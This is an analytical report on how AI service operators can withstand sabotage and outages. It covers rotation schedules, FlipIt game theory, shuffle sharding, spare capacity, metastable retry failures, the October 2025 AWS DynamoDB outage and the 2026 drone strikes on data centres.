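Suppose an intruder needs three uninterrupted days on a server to reach the control plane, and loses all progress whenever the operator rebuilds the server. Daily rebuilding stops this attack. With weekly rebuilding, an intruder who starts at a random moment has a four in seven chance of finishing in time, and can try again after a failure. But if the attack takes only three hours, as in some of the cases Anthropic described, an intruder who starts at a random moment will finish before the next daily rebuild seven times out of eight.

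Other attacks don't build up progress. An attacker may be waiting for an employee to open a malicious attachment, which is about as likely to happen today as tomorrow. If this works once in ten days on average, rebuilding every day does not lengthen the wait, but it does shorten the attacker's stay. With an average of *λ* successes a day and a reset every *R* days, the attacker is in control for a share of the time equal to

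1 − (1 − e^(−*λR*)) / (*λR*).

Here *λ* is 0.1, so daily resets reduce the attacker's share to about 5 per cent. Weekly resets leave it at 28 per cent and monthly resets at 68 per cent. Without resets, the share approaches 100 per cent, because the attacker gets in once and stays.

Whether rotation helps depends on how long the attacker needs access. With daily resets, an attacker would break in about 35 times a year and keep access for about 12 hours each time on average. A thief who needs nine days of access to copy a one-terabyte model through a capped connection would have to resume the copy at each break-in, and would take about six months. A saboteur who needs ten minutes to shut the service down would succeed at the first break-in, as early as without rotation.

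Rotation does little against an attacker who guesses, because it can at most double the average number of tries needed. Suppose a server is at one of *N* addresses. If the address stays fixed, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs about *N*/2 tries on average. If the operator picks a new address at random after every try, wrong guesses no longer rule anything out, so each try succeeds with probability 1/*N* and the attacker needs *N* tries on average. Changing the address more often than that adds no further protection.

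In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) studied a defence that places the parts of a program at random positions in memory. They concluded that changing the positions more often adds "at most 1 bit of security", which means it at most doubles the average time an attack takes. Their attack on a web server had to find the right one of 65,536 positions and took 216 seconds on average. Constant rotation would have extended that to about seven minutes.

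A larger search space helps far more than rotation. With 40 random bits instead of 16, the same attack would take over a century on average. Similarly, moving a server among 256 addresses does little to hide it from scans. Placing it in a single subnetwork of IPv6, the newer form of internet addressing, hides it much better, because the subnetwork normally has 2⁶⁴ addresses. Rotation does help if the address leaks, for example through an old DNS record, because the leaked address stops working after the next change.

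### A game of repeated takeovers

To study how often a defender should reset a system, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, described a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a key or a server. Each player has a button. Pressing it gives that player control and costs a fixed amount. Neither player sees the other's moves, so a player finds out who had control only by pressing the button. A player's benefit is

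share of time in control − cost of a move × moves per day,

where the cost is in days of control. The defender's move might be a reinstallation or a new password, and the attacker's might be a fresh break-in.

In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals but start at random times. Suppose the defender resets daily and the attacker returns every four days. The attacker has a one in four chance of moving on any given day, and then keeps control for an average of half a day until the next reset. The attacker therefore has control for 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5 per cent of the time. Resetting twice a day would halve this to 6.25 per cent. If instead the attacker moved daily and the defender reset every four days, the defender would have control for only 12.5 per cent of the time.

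How often each player should move depends on both players' costs. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker as much as a day of control is worth, while a reset costs the defender a tenth of that. Neither player can gain by changing pace if the defender resets every two days and the attacker breaks in every twenty. The attacker then has control 5 per cent of the time but spends as much on break-ins as that control is worth, so the net benefit is zero. The defender's net benefit is 0.90, which is 0.95 from control minus 0.05 spent on resets. If the defender resets even slightly more often, an average break-in earns less than it costs, and a rational attacker who can't time break-ins to follow resets gives up.

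The strongest argument for fast rotation depends on making resets easy. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend virtual machines, software copies of a computer that an operator can discard and rebuild from a clean original. They also distinguish strong moves from weak ones. For example, if an attacker got in through a zero-day flaw, reinstalling the software will recover the machine but patching it won't.

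The FlipIt game fits an attacker who wants lasting control. Van Dijk and colleagues contrast this attacker with one on a one-time mission, and most sabotage is of the second kind.

A real service also has more than one resource to defend. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes an extension called FlipThem, in which the attacker needs either all of several resources or any one of them. If an attacker controls each of three resources 12.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the attacker controls all three at once only 0.2 per cent of the time, but at least one 33 per cent of the time. Stopping an AI service is usually the second case, which is easier for the attacker, because losing the gateway or the identity service alone may be enough.

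### When the attacker knows the schedule

If the defender resets at midnight every day, an attacker who knows this can break in at 00:05 and stay until the next reset. The usual remedy is to reset at random moments, so that the time since the last reset gives no information about the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that an attacker who learns, at each break-in, when the last reset happened can then do no better than break in at regular intervals. The table shows the percentage of time the attacker has control under each kind of schedule, with an average of one reset a day.

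| Attacker | Reset at the same time every day | Resets at random moments |
|---|---|---|
| Returns every four days, schedule unknown | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| Returns every four days, schedule known | 25 | 24.5 |
| Returns every day, schedule unknown | 50 | 63 |
| Returns every day, schedule known | nearly 100 | 63 |

Random timing has a drawback because some of the gaps are long, and an attacker who arrives without any knowledge of the timing is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one. Van Dijk and colleagues found that a fixed wait followed by a random one worked better for the defender than purely random timing. If the fixed wait is half a day and the random wait averages half a day, the attacker in the top row would have control for about 16 per cent of the time.

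The rotation schedule may not stay secret, because an attacker can record when old keys stop working. Software can also automate the learning. *QFlip* (2019) does this for the security game FlipIt using reinforcement learning, a method that improves by trial and reward.

Random timing also helps only if the attacker can't easily check whether a reset has happened. Someone with a stolen password can try to log in every few minutes, and will notice the change soon after it happens. The attacker's share of time in control then depends on how long it takes to get back in. If that takes six hours and the operator resets daily, the attacker has control 75 per cent of the time, whether the resets come at midnight or at a random hour. Rotation then works only if the operator resets again before the attacker can get back in, as in the example of the three-day intrusion.

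### Why routine password changes lost support

A reset helps only if the attacker can't derive the new secret from the old one. People often change a password by adding a digit or replacing a letter with a symbol, so Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested how much protection a forced change gives. They obtained password histories from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change passwords every three months. The histories were stored as hashes, which can be used to check a guess but not to read the password directly. Using standard cracking tools and their own method, they recovered at least one password for 7,936 accounts.

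They then wrote a program that starts from an old password and tries likely changes in order of past success. On average it found the later password in 41 per cent of the accounts they studied, in under three seconds each. To guess that fast, an attacker needs a copy of the password's hash or a file encrypted with the password. Against a login page that allows only a few attempts, the program found 17 per cent of the new passwords in fewer than five expected guesses. For users who had made such a change before, the best success rate rose to 63 per cent.

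The study covered only the 7,752 accounts with a suitable password to start from, which leaves out people whose passwords were never cracked. Even if the program had failed on all the excluded accounts, its offline success rate across all accounts would still have been about 31 per cent. The study also had no comparison group without forced changes, so it could not show whether expiry made people choose weaker passwords in the first place.

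In 2017, NIST's digital identity guidelines advised against routine password changes, and the 2025 revision prohibits organisations that follow it from requiring them. Both versions still call for a new password when there is evidence that someone has stolen the old one. This advice concerns secrets that people choose and remember. A computer can generate a new API key at random, so the old key doesn't help an attacker guess it. An operator can therefore follow NIST on staff passwords and still replace machine keys every day.

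### Moving target defence and its sceptics

A moving target defence keeps changing the system it protects. Its advocates argue that an attacker who has to start again after every change will spend more and succeed less often. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight compared randomising a program's memory layout or instructions repeatedly with doing so once, and found that the benefit of repeating it was often much smaller than people expect.

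| Attack | Example | Benefit of repeated changes |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Exploiting a flaw that the randomisation doesn't affect | None |
| Deputy | Making the program apply the secret randomisation to the attacker's input | None |
| Guessing | Trying one position after another | At most doubles the time |
| Probing | Making the program leak a position, then using it at once | Some, if changes are extremely frequent |
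| Incremental | Working out a long key one piece at a time | Possibly large |

Rotation helps most against the incremental attack, in which the attacker guesses a key one byte at a time. Suppose a key has four bytes, each with 256 possible values, and the attacker can tell when one byte is right. Without rotation, finding the whole key takes about 514 tries on average, compared with two billion if all four bytes had to be guessed together. Every change of key sends the attacker back to the first byte. The next table gives the average number of tries needed under the assumptions of Evans and colleagues, and the time they take at 150 tries a second, about the speed of the attack by Shacham and colleagues.

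| Key changes | Average tries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 514 | 3 seconds |
| After every 100 tries | about 110,000 | 12 minutes |
| After every 50 tries | about 930,000 | 1.7 hours |
| After every 25 tries | about 8.5 million | 16 hours |
| After every 4 tries | about 17 billion | 3.6 years |

Changing the key after every 100 tries multiplies the attacker's work by more than 200, but an automated attack would still finish within minutes, so Evans and colleagues consider that rate ineffective. They report a system that changed its keys every tenth of a second and slowed the program by 14 per cent on average. An attacker making 150 tries a second would get 15 tries per key. An operator can also change the key whenever a program crashes, because wrong guesses often cause crashes. However, an attacker may find a way to guess without crashing anything.

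This kind of defence has a serious drawback for availability, because randomisation often turns a successful break-in into a crash. Evans and colleagues count that as a success because a crash doesn't expose any confidential data, but an attacker who wanted an outage would have caused one.

FlipIt's case for fast resets and the sceptics' case against them can both be right, because they rest on different assumptions about how much effort the attacker needs to return. In FlipIt, every break-in takes as much effort as the last. That is plausible if the attacker has to deceive another employee each time, but someone who has written a program to exploit a software flaw can run it again after each reset with almost no effort. Each reset then takes the defender more effort than each break-in takes the attacker, and in FlipIt the player whose moves take more effort gets no net benefit when both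 move at their best regular pace. An operator should therefore find out how the attacker gets in before paying for faster rotation.

### Recent tests

*MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that keeps changing traffic routes inside a company network. The simulated attacker had to break into a public web server, move on to an application server and steal data from a database. Changing the routes at short intervals reduced the attacker's success rate to between 4 and 20 per cent, depending on the attack method, and attacks took 160 to 311 seconds to complete. The changes did not interrupt the service, and throughput improved by up to 30.9 per cent.

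These are good results for a single attempt, but even at a success rate of 4 per cent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 17 independent attempts. At five minutes each, those would take 85 minutes. The network had only four switches and five other machines. The attacker knew that the network used a changing defence but not its schedule, and the tests did not measure protection against DDoS attacks. Farhad and colleagues point out that earlier studies used different networks, attackers and measures, so their results are hard to compare.

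*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) simulated an attack on a power grid. The attacker collected measurements while the defence was changing the grid's settings, then trained a machine-learning model on them to produce false measurements that looked genuine. The longer the attacker's record, the fewer false measurements the grid's error checks caught. Detection fell fastest when the defence chose its changes by weighing costs against benefits. The study's remedy is a program that generates more varied changes, to give the attacker fewer recurring patterns to reuse.

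This weakness could affect any rotation that returns to old settings. An operator who switches daily among five sets of filter rules saves the work of writing new ones, but an attacker who can get past one set can send the same request every day and get through every fifth day on average. An attacker who can get past all five can get through every day. A power grid differs greatly from an AI service, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly this would happen at a gateway.

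### Moving customers between servers

Rotation can also help find attackers. *Catch Me If You Can* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2014) proposed a defence for cloud services in which the operator starts extra copies of the servers under attack and reassigns their customers among them. Suppose 1,000 customers, ten of them attackers, are spread at random over 100 servers, ten to a server. About 90 servers will have no attacker, so their roughly 900 customers can work undisturbed. Reassigning the remaining hundred or so at random among the same ten servers would free about a third of them, and extra servers would free more. After a few rounds, most of the customers still on attacked servers are attackers.

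This works even when the operator can't recognise hostile requests, as long as it can tell which servers are in trouble. That makes it attractive against attacks such as memory exhaustion, in which each request may look ordinary. To identify the attackers, Yang, Misra and Rubenstein repeatedly reshuffle users among servers, record which servers are in trouble and give each user a score. In the example, an honest user has about a 9 per cent chance of sharing a server with an attacker in any one round, and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so four times running. A user who is on a troubled server every time is therefore almost certainly hostile.

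An attacker who understands the method can stay quiet in half the rounds, but this would halve the damage. Over 20 rounds, the attacker's account would still be on a troubled server about ten times, compared with about once for an honest customer. Replacing accounts works better for the attacker because every new account starts with a clean record.

Reshuffling customers between servers works less well when there are many attackers. If 24,000 of a million accounts are hostile and each of 1,000 servers has 1,000 customers, practically every server will contain an attacker, and a round of reshuffling will free nobody. The operator would free the most customers per round by putting about 41 on each server. 37 per cent of the servers would then have no attacker, so each round would free about 15,000 customers while everyone else waited. Adding servers would speed this up, but it is expensive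 for an AI company because each one needs enough accelerators to hold the whole model.

Proxies, which pass requests on to the servers behind them, are much easier to shuffle. *Cloud-Side Shuffling Defenses Against DDoS Attacks on Proxied Multiserver Systems* distinguishes large floods, which may hit the proxies, from low-volume attacks on the application servers behind them. Changing the proxies' addresses can help against a botnet that is still searching for targets. It doesn't protect accelerator memory, because an attacker's long prompts still reach the accelerators through whichever proxy is in use.

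### What rotation costs

Moving a customer to different accelerators during a conversation creates extra work that ordinary websites don't have. The accelerators that handled the earlier messages may still hold the KV cache for the conversation. If they do, and a new message of 100 tokens follows 20,000 tokens of earlier text, they process only the 100. A different group of accelerators must process all 20,100, about 200 times as many, unless the operator copies the cache across. Reshuffling every customer during an attack would therefore add a great deal of work just when capacity is short.

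Rebuilding servers also reduces capacity. If a group of accelerators needs ten minutes to finish its current requests, restart and load the model, rebuilding it daily takes up 0.7 per cent of its time and rebuilding it hourly takes up 17 per cent. The operator has to stagger the rebuilds, because rebuilding every group at once would cause an outage.

Many services give each user a login token signed with a secret key. If the operator replaces the key and rejects the old one immediately, everyone has to sign in again at once. Operators usually avoid this by accepting both keys for a while, but that also gives a thief longer to use a stolen key. If the key is replaced every day, one stolen at a random moment works for another 12 hours on average with no overlap, or 36 hours with a day's overlap. Even 36 hours is far better than leaving a key in use for years, as Microsoft did with one that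 hackers used in 2023 to forge access to customers' email.

Short-lived credentials also make the service more dependent on the identity service that issues them. Suppose tokens last an hour, customers' software renews them at evenly spread times, and the identity service fails for 40 minutes. By the end of the outage, two thirds of customers have lost access. If tokens lasted a day, the same outage would affect about 3 per cent. But a stolen token could then be used for up to a day, so the operator has to choose between limiting the use of stolen tokens and keeping customers connected during an identity outage.

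Websites across the internet are having to rotate their certificates more often. A certificate confirms that a public key belongs to a website, and browsers won't connect normally once it has expired. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to shorten the maximum certificate lifetime in steps. The limit was 398 days until March 2026 and is now 200 days. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

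The main security argument for shorter certificate lifetimes is that browsers don't reliably detect when an issuer cancels a certificate early, so a thief with the private key can often use it until the certificate expires. If thefts happen at random times, the certificate's average remaining life at the time of theft falls from 199 days under the old 398-day maximum to about 24 days under the final 47-day maximum. This benefit depends on creating a new private key at each renewal, because a stolen key also works with any new certificate that reuses it.

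Each renewal can also fail. In December 2018 an expired certificate in software from Ericsson, which makes telephone network equipment, cut off mobile data for customers of the British operator O2 for most of a day. A company that renews 500 certificates once a year, and fails once in 1,000 renewals, can expect one failure every two years. If it renews each certificate eight times a year, it can expect four failures a year. Supporters of short lifetimes reply that companies will have to automate the work, and that people are more likely to forget a yearly task than software is to miss a monthly one. They are right if automation cuts the failure rate per renewal to an eighth or less. Renewing early also helps, because if software tries to renew a 47-day certificate on day 30, staff have 17 days to notice and repair a failure before any customer loses the service.

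## Can the service be divided so that one loss does not stop it?

A saboteur who needs only ten minutes of access can stop a service no matter how often the operator rotates keys and servers. Operators therefore also try to limit how many customers one successful attack can affect, usually by dividing the service into cells, which are self-contained copies that each handle some of the customers. If an attacker stops one of ten equal cells, nine tenths of the customers should be unaffected.

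A cell needs its own copy of everything its requests pass through, including the gateway, the rate-limit records, the scheduler and the accelerators. A calculation in Amazon Web Services' *Static stability using Availability Zones* shows why. Suppose a cloud region has three zones, and one has a fault that automatic health checks miss. If a request passes through *N* services and each picks a zone at random, the request avoids the faulty zone with probability (2/3)ᴺ. With five services, that is only 13 per cent. If the request stays in the zone where it started, the probability is 2/3, however many services it needs.

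The cells still share a router, which sends each customer to the right cell. Operators keep it as simple as they can so that they rarely have to change it. They can also update one cell at a time. AWS, for example, updates the software in the zones behind its rented servers on different days, so that a faulty update affects only one zone.

### Shuffle sharding

AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* starts with eight servers that each handle requests from every customer. If one customer's requests crash a server, the other servers take over those requests and crash too. Dividing the eight servers into four fixed pairs, or shards, limits the loss to one pair and a quarter of the customers.

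Shuffle sharding gives each customer a pair of servers chosen from all eight. There are 28 possible pairs (8 × 7 / 2). If a hostile customer disables both of their servers, about 1 in 28 of the other customers has the same pair and loses all service. Another 12 in 28 lose one of their two servers, and 15 in 28 lose neither.

Customers who lose one of their two servers can continue only if their software retries on the other and that server has spare capacity. The six remaining servers now carry 27/28 of the load that eight carried before, so each must do about 29 per cent more work.

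AWS developed the method for Route 53, its DNS service. Route 53 assigns each customer's domain to four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations. No two domains share more than two servers. When a flood hits one domain, AWS can move that domain to capacity reserved for attacks. AWS reports that other customers notice nothing, but gives no figures from real attacks.

An attacker with several accounts can do more damage. The table shows the percentage of other customers affected in the eight-server example if each hostile account disables a different pair of servers.

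| Hostile accounts | Fixed pairs: lose all service | Shuffled pairs: lose all service | Shuffled pairs: lose one server of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 43 |
| 2 | 50 | 21 | 57 |
| 3 | 75 | 54 | 43 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Shuffle sharding therefore works well against a single customer who is hostile or whose software has gone wrong. It would do little against a network of 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which would probably be spread across every server. The operator can reduce this danger by keeping new accounts in separate cells from established customers.

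AI services also have fewer units to shuffle than a DNS service, because each "server" in the scheme has to be a group of accelerators that holds a whole model. If a rarely used model runs on only two groups, all its customers share the same pair.

### The price of surviving a loss

Customers of a lost site need somewhere else to go. If *k* equal sites share the demand and one fails, each survivor has to handle 1/(*k* − 1) of it. Since any site may be the one that fails, all *k* need that much capacity, so the total exceeds demand by

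*k*/(*k* − 1) − 1 = 1/(*k* − 1).

To survive the loss of two sites, the operator needs spare capacity of 2/(*k* − 2).

| Equal sites | Spare capacity to survive one loss | Spare capacity to survive two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% of demand | Impossible |
| 3 | 50% | 200% |
| 4 | 33% | 100% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% |

AWS follows the rule for three zones in several of its own services, so each zone normally carries about two thirds of the load it has handled in tests.

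Real sites differ in size, so a service needs enough spare capacity to cover the loss of its largest one. Suppose a company has one site with 60 units of capacity and three with 20 each, and demand is 90 units. Its total capacity of 120 exceeds demand by a third. That would be enough to cover the loss of one of four equal sites, but if the company loses its 60-unit site, it can meet only two thirds of demand.

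For an AI company, the spare capacity is accelerators that could be serving paying customers. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, and that full fault tolerance requires duplicating the AI hardware as well as the power and cooling. It also cites an estimate that 60 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 had stalled by May 2026. The organisation has a reason to stress the shortage, because it wants the US government to speed up construction, but Guo and Tomlinson also describe accelerators as scarce.

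Renting more machines only after a failure would be cheaper, but AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* warns that this works poorly in a large failure, because it needs a working control plane and enough free machines elsewhere. Other customers of the failed region will want the same machines at the same time.

An AI company can also get some value from its spare accelerators by using them for training or overnight document processing and interrupting that work in an emergency. However, the company has to stop that work and load the model that customers use before the accelerators can help, which takes time and requires a working scheduler.

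### Running a reduced service

An operator without enough spare capacity can serve some requests with a smaller model instead of turning customers away. If a company with four equal sites and no spare capacity loses one, it can do 75 per cent of its normal work. If the smaller model needs a fifth as much computing per request, moving a share *x* of requests to it reduces the work to 1 − 0.8*x* of the normal amount. Moving about 31 per cent of requests is then enough to serve everyone. The surviving sites should already have the smaller model in memory, because loading it after the loss would use capacity they are short of.

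Shorter answers also help. Halving the length of every answer halves the number of tokens the model has to write and cuts the memory the answers use over time to about a quarter.

Alongside these measures, the operator can queue requests by priority, for example by putting a hospital's requests ahead of those from free accounts and overnight work last. It has to decide the order in advance, since staff won't have time to negotiate with customers during an attack.

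Some customers would rather have no answer than a worse one. Software written for one model may mishandle another's output, and a computer program cut off partway is usually useless. Operators can let customers choose beforehand whether to accept a worse answer or get none, and can mark every answer with the model that produced it. They also need to test the smaller model's safeguards as carefully as the main model's. Otherwise, an attacker could overload the service to reach a model that is easier to misuse.

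### Keeping going without the control plane

A statically stable system continues its existing work when something it depends on fails, though it may miss updates. For example, each physical machine that hosts AWS's rented servers stores the information it needs to route network traffic. If the control plane fails, customers can't start new servers or change settings, but the servers they already have can still communicate.

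AWS separates the control plane, which changes the system's configuration, from the data plane, which handles requests, because the control plane has more parts and is therefore more likely to fail. An AI company can do the same by letting gateways and accelerators keep running on the last configuration they received. If an attacker then disabled the control plane, the service would continue to run, but the company could not change its configuration until the control plane was restored.

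The drawback is that bans and other security changes don't reach the gateways either. If staff revoke a stolen key during the failure, a gateway working from an old list will still accept it. The operator can make old lists expire after a few hours, but then a longer failure will stop honest customers too.

### The AWS failure of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in one shared system disrupted most AWS services in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the disruption to the system that keeps the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. A program called the Planner writes one plan for the whole region, listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in three different zones and apply the plan.

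One Enactor had fallen far behind and was still applying an old plan when another finished applying a new one. The slow Enactor had checked that its plan was current only before it started, so it overwrote the new plan with the old one. The other Enactor then deleted the old plan during a routine clean-up. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the database's regional address stopped pointing to any server, and the software could not repair it. Running the three Enactors in separate zones protected them from a fire or a power cut, but not from this fault, because they all worked on the same plan and the same records.

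Servers that customers had already started stayed healthy throughout, as static stability requires. Customers could not start new ones, because the system that manages the physical machines depends on DynamoDB. Redshift, a service for analysing data, was less stable because credentials on some of its machines expired during the failure, and its software tried to replace those machines, which was impossible. AWS finished restoring Redshift more than a day after it had repaired DynamoDB's address. An AI service with short-lived credentials could fail in the same way.

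Some of the effects spread beyond the region. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers everywhere could not run queries with ordinary AWS user credentials, because a defect made the software consult a system in Northern Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but then refused legitimate users because a system that looks up accounts was returning wrong answers. The site's designers had planned for that system to stop responding, but not for it to respond incorrectly.

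According to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), the failure took the messaging service Signal offline for hours. Engineers then debated whether to use several regions or leave the public cloud (InfoQ, 2025). Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although they no longer exactly matched the tables in Northern Virginia.

### Why a service can stay down after the repair

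AWS had restored the database's address by 2:25 a.m., but customers could not start new servers normally until 1:50 p.m. The system that manages physical machines had to renew a time-limited registration, or lease, with each machine, and there were so many that leases expired before it could finish. Each expired lease added another task to its queue. Engineers had no prepared procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting the management system's computers, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. the system had renewed every lease.

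A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its trigger has gone, because the system's own reactions sustain it. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) described the pattern using failures at Facebook. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) drew on a search of hundreds of public incident reports to study 22 such failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages over about a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, which most often lasted between four and ten hours. The sample leaves out failures too small for a public report, and some classifications rest on judgement, so it is better evidence of how these failures work than of how common they are.

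*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Customers' software retries any request that goes unanswered for four steps. If a surge leaves more than 140 requests in the queue (four steps' work), every new request waits longer than four steps, so the software retries it at least once. The server then receives at least 60 requests per step, and the queue keeps growing after the surge ends. Without retries, the server would clear a backlog of 140 in 28 steps. With a normal load of 15, it could recover from a backlog slightly over 140 even with retries, because it would receive only about 30 requests per step.

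This makes metastable failure attractive to a saboteur. Most floods last less than ten minutes, but one that starts a retry loop could cause an outage lasting hours, because retries from legitimate customers would keep the service overloaded after the flood ends.

In the example, the failure disappears if customers' software waits longer before each retry than before the last, or if the server handles new requests before repeated ones. Limiting the number of retries doesn't remove it, since even one retry per request overloads the server. An attacker can ignore the waiting times and disguise repeated requests as new, but honest customers' retries keep the loop going, and the operator can influence those through the software it gives customers.

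Operators usually end such failures by refusing work, as they did in over 55 per cent of the cases Huang and colleagues examined. Farahbakhsh and colleagues consider this a poor remedy because it does not address the real cause, which is the order in which the server handles requests. Refusing work is still useful in an emergency, when nobody has time to redesign the queue.

These failures are harder to prevent because operators can't easily tell which systems are at risk. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in its model, such a failure requires a feedback loop, but many harmless systems also contain loops, including an ordinary queue. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable.

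The simplest precaution is to keep enough capacity free that a surge can't start the loop. *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) argues that this is sometimes impossible. It is also often expensive. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90 per cent of requests, the service can handle 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Few operators would give up the cache to avoid this risk.

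### How failover can spread an overload

Suppose four equal sites each run at 80 per cent of capacity. If one fails and its traffic moves to the other three, each would need to run at about 107 per cent. If the overload then stops another site, the last two would each need to run at 160 per cent. The operator can prevent this by limiting how much traffic each site accepts. The three surviving sites have room for three quarters of the lost site's traffic. Refusing the rest turns away about 6 per cent of all requests and keeps the three sites running.

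For an AI service, the extra load may exceed these figures. The lost site held the KV cache for its customers' conversations, so the other sites must process those conversations again from the beginning. An operator planning for failover should therefore measure the computation that redirected customers require, because counting their requests would greatly underestimate the load.

Automatic failover can also remove capacity that still works. On the morning of 20 October, AWS's load balancers began using new servers before the servers' network settings had arrived. Healthy machines failed their health checks, and automatic failover took capacity out of service. Engineers ended the connection errors at 9:36 a.m. by turning this failover off. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove this way. An attacker who can make healthy machines fail these checks could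 cause the same damage, so AI companies need a similar limit.

### Few sites or many?

Every site that serves a model needs a copy of its weights, so dividing a service across more sites gives thieves more places to steal them from. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how AI companies can protect weights from theft but did not cover availability. A company that worries mainly about theft has reason to use few sites, because it can guard two better than ten on the same budget and fewer people come near the weights. Unlike an outage, a theft is permanent, and RAND points out that a thief who has the weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

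OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A company that rents accelerators from several suppliers, as Anthropic does, has more places to protect. RAND notes that a model must be online to be commercially useful, which limits how far a company can isolate it.

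The American Security Project worries more about interruption. It argues that market concentration creates single points of failure for the whole country, and calls for more data centres, some of them hundreds of miles apart.

To estimate roughly what each side gains, suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance per year of having its weights stolen and a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed, and that all these events are independent. Suppose also that the operator keeps just enough spare capacity to survive the loss of one site and can't rebuild within the year.

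| Sites | Spare capacity | Chance of at least one theft | Chance of losing two or more sites | Demand the rest can meet after two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.25% | 0% |
| 4 | 33% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 9.6% | 8.6% | 89% |

Theft is almost five times as likely with ten sites as with two. Losing two sites is also more likely, but a company with ten can still meet most of the demand afterwards, while a company with two has no sites left.

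The result depends heavily on how independent the sites are. If thieves usually work through a stolen administrator account that reaches every site, the number of copies matters much less, which weakens the case for concentration. The case for dispersal is weaker if a single event can disable several sites, such as the failure of a shared control plane or a war like the one in which drones hit three AWS facilities on 1 March 2026. More sites help only if they are far enough apart and staff can run them separately. Germany met some of the drawbacks of dispersal when it spread out its industry during the Second World War.

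The two sides also have different models in mind. The theft of a very dangerous model could do more harm than a long outage, but this is hardly true of a small model similar to ones anyone can download. A company could therefore keep its strongest model at a few well-guarded sites and put smaller ones at many others. If it lost a main site, customers would get the reduced service described earlier. This seems a better compromise than treating all models alike, although it doesn't help customers whose work needs the strongest model.

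### Buying from several providers

Customers can protect themselves by using more than one AI provider. Suppose each of two providers is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, that rises to about 18 hours.

Two providers may fail together because they share a rented data centre, a cloud region or a company that filters their traffic. Customers can ask providers about these dependencies but may not get a full answer. After the outages of 3 September 2026, for example, outsiders could not establish whether Claude and Grok had failed for the same reason.

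Customers can also create a single point of failure themselves. Many send all their requests through one program that chooses among providers, and if it fails, they lose access to every provider at once. The program also holds the keys to all their provider accounts. When hackers hid credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, one such program, they could have stolen a customer's keys to every provider it used.

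A second provider may lack spare capacity when customers need it most. Suppose a provider that serves 40 per cent of all demand fails, and its competitors, which serve the other 60 per cent, have spare capacity equal to a tenth of their own load. That spare capacity is 6 per cent of all demand, so they can take on only 15 per cent of the displaced work. If they accept more, the attack on one company overloads the others, and their customers suffer too. A customer who depends on a second provider should therefore reserve capacity by contract, which costs money even in years when it isn't needed.

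Changing models takes preparation too. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, and a rarely used account may have low rate limits. Customers can deal with both problems by sending the second provider perhaps a tenth of their normal traffic. This keeps the keys and limits current and shows how the models differ before an emergency. But that provider then receives the customer's data every day, which some customers' privacy rules will not allow.

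## What protects the buildings, power and cooling?

Splitting a service across several sites helps only if some of them survive. Before 2026, operators planned mainly for accidents, such as a fire in one building, which rarely affect two distant sites in the same week. Then drones and missiles hit several data centres in one region within days of each other. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026, with more since.

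### The strikes of 2026

AWS has three availability zones in the United Arab Emirates. According to AWS's status log (2026), objects struck a data centre in one of them at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March and started a fire. The fire service cut off the building's power, including its generators. For the rest of that day, customers who had spread their software across the zones could continue, although some kinds of machine became harder to get.

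About 17 hours after AWS's first notice, a second zone began to fail. Customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region. AWS's main storage service can survive the loss of one zone, but after it lost two, many requests failed. AWS then disclosed that drones had hit two of its UAE buildings directly and that a nearby strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and interrupted power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. Fortune (2026) attributed the drones to Iran, which was retaliating for US and Israeli attacks.

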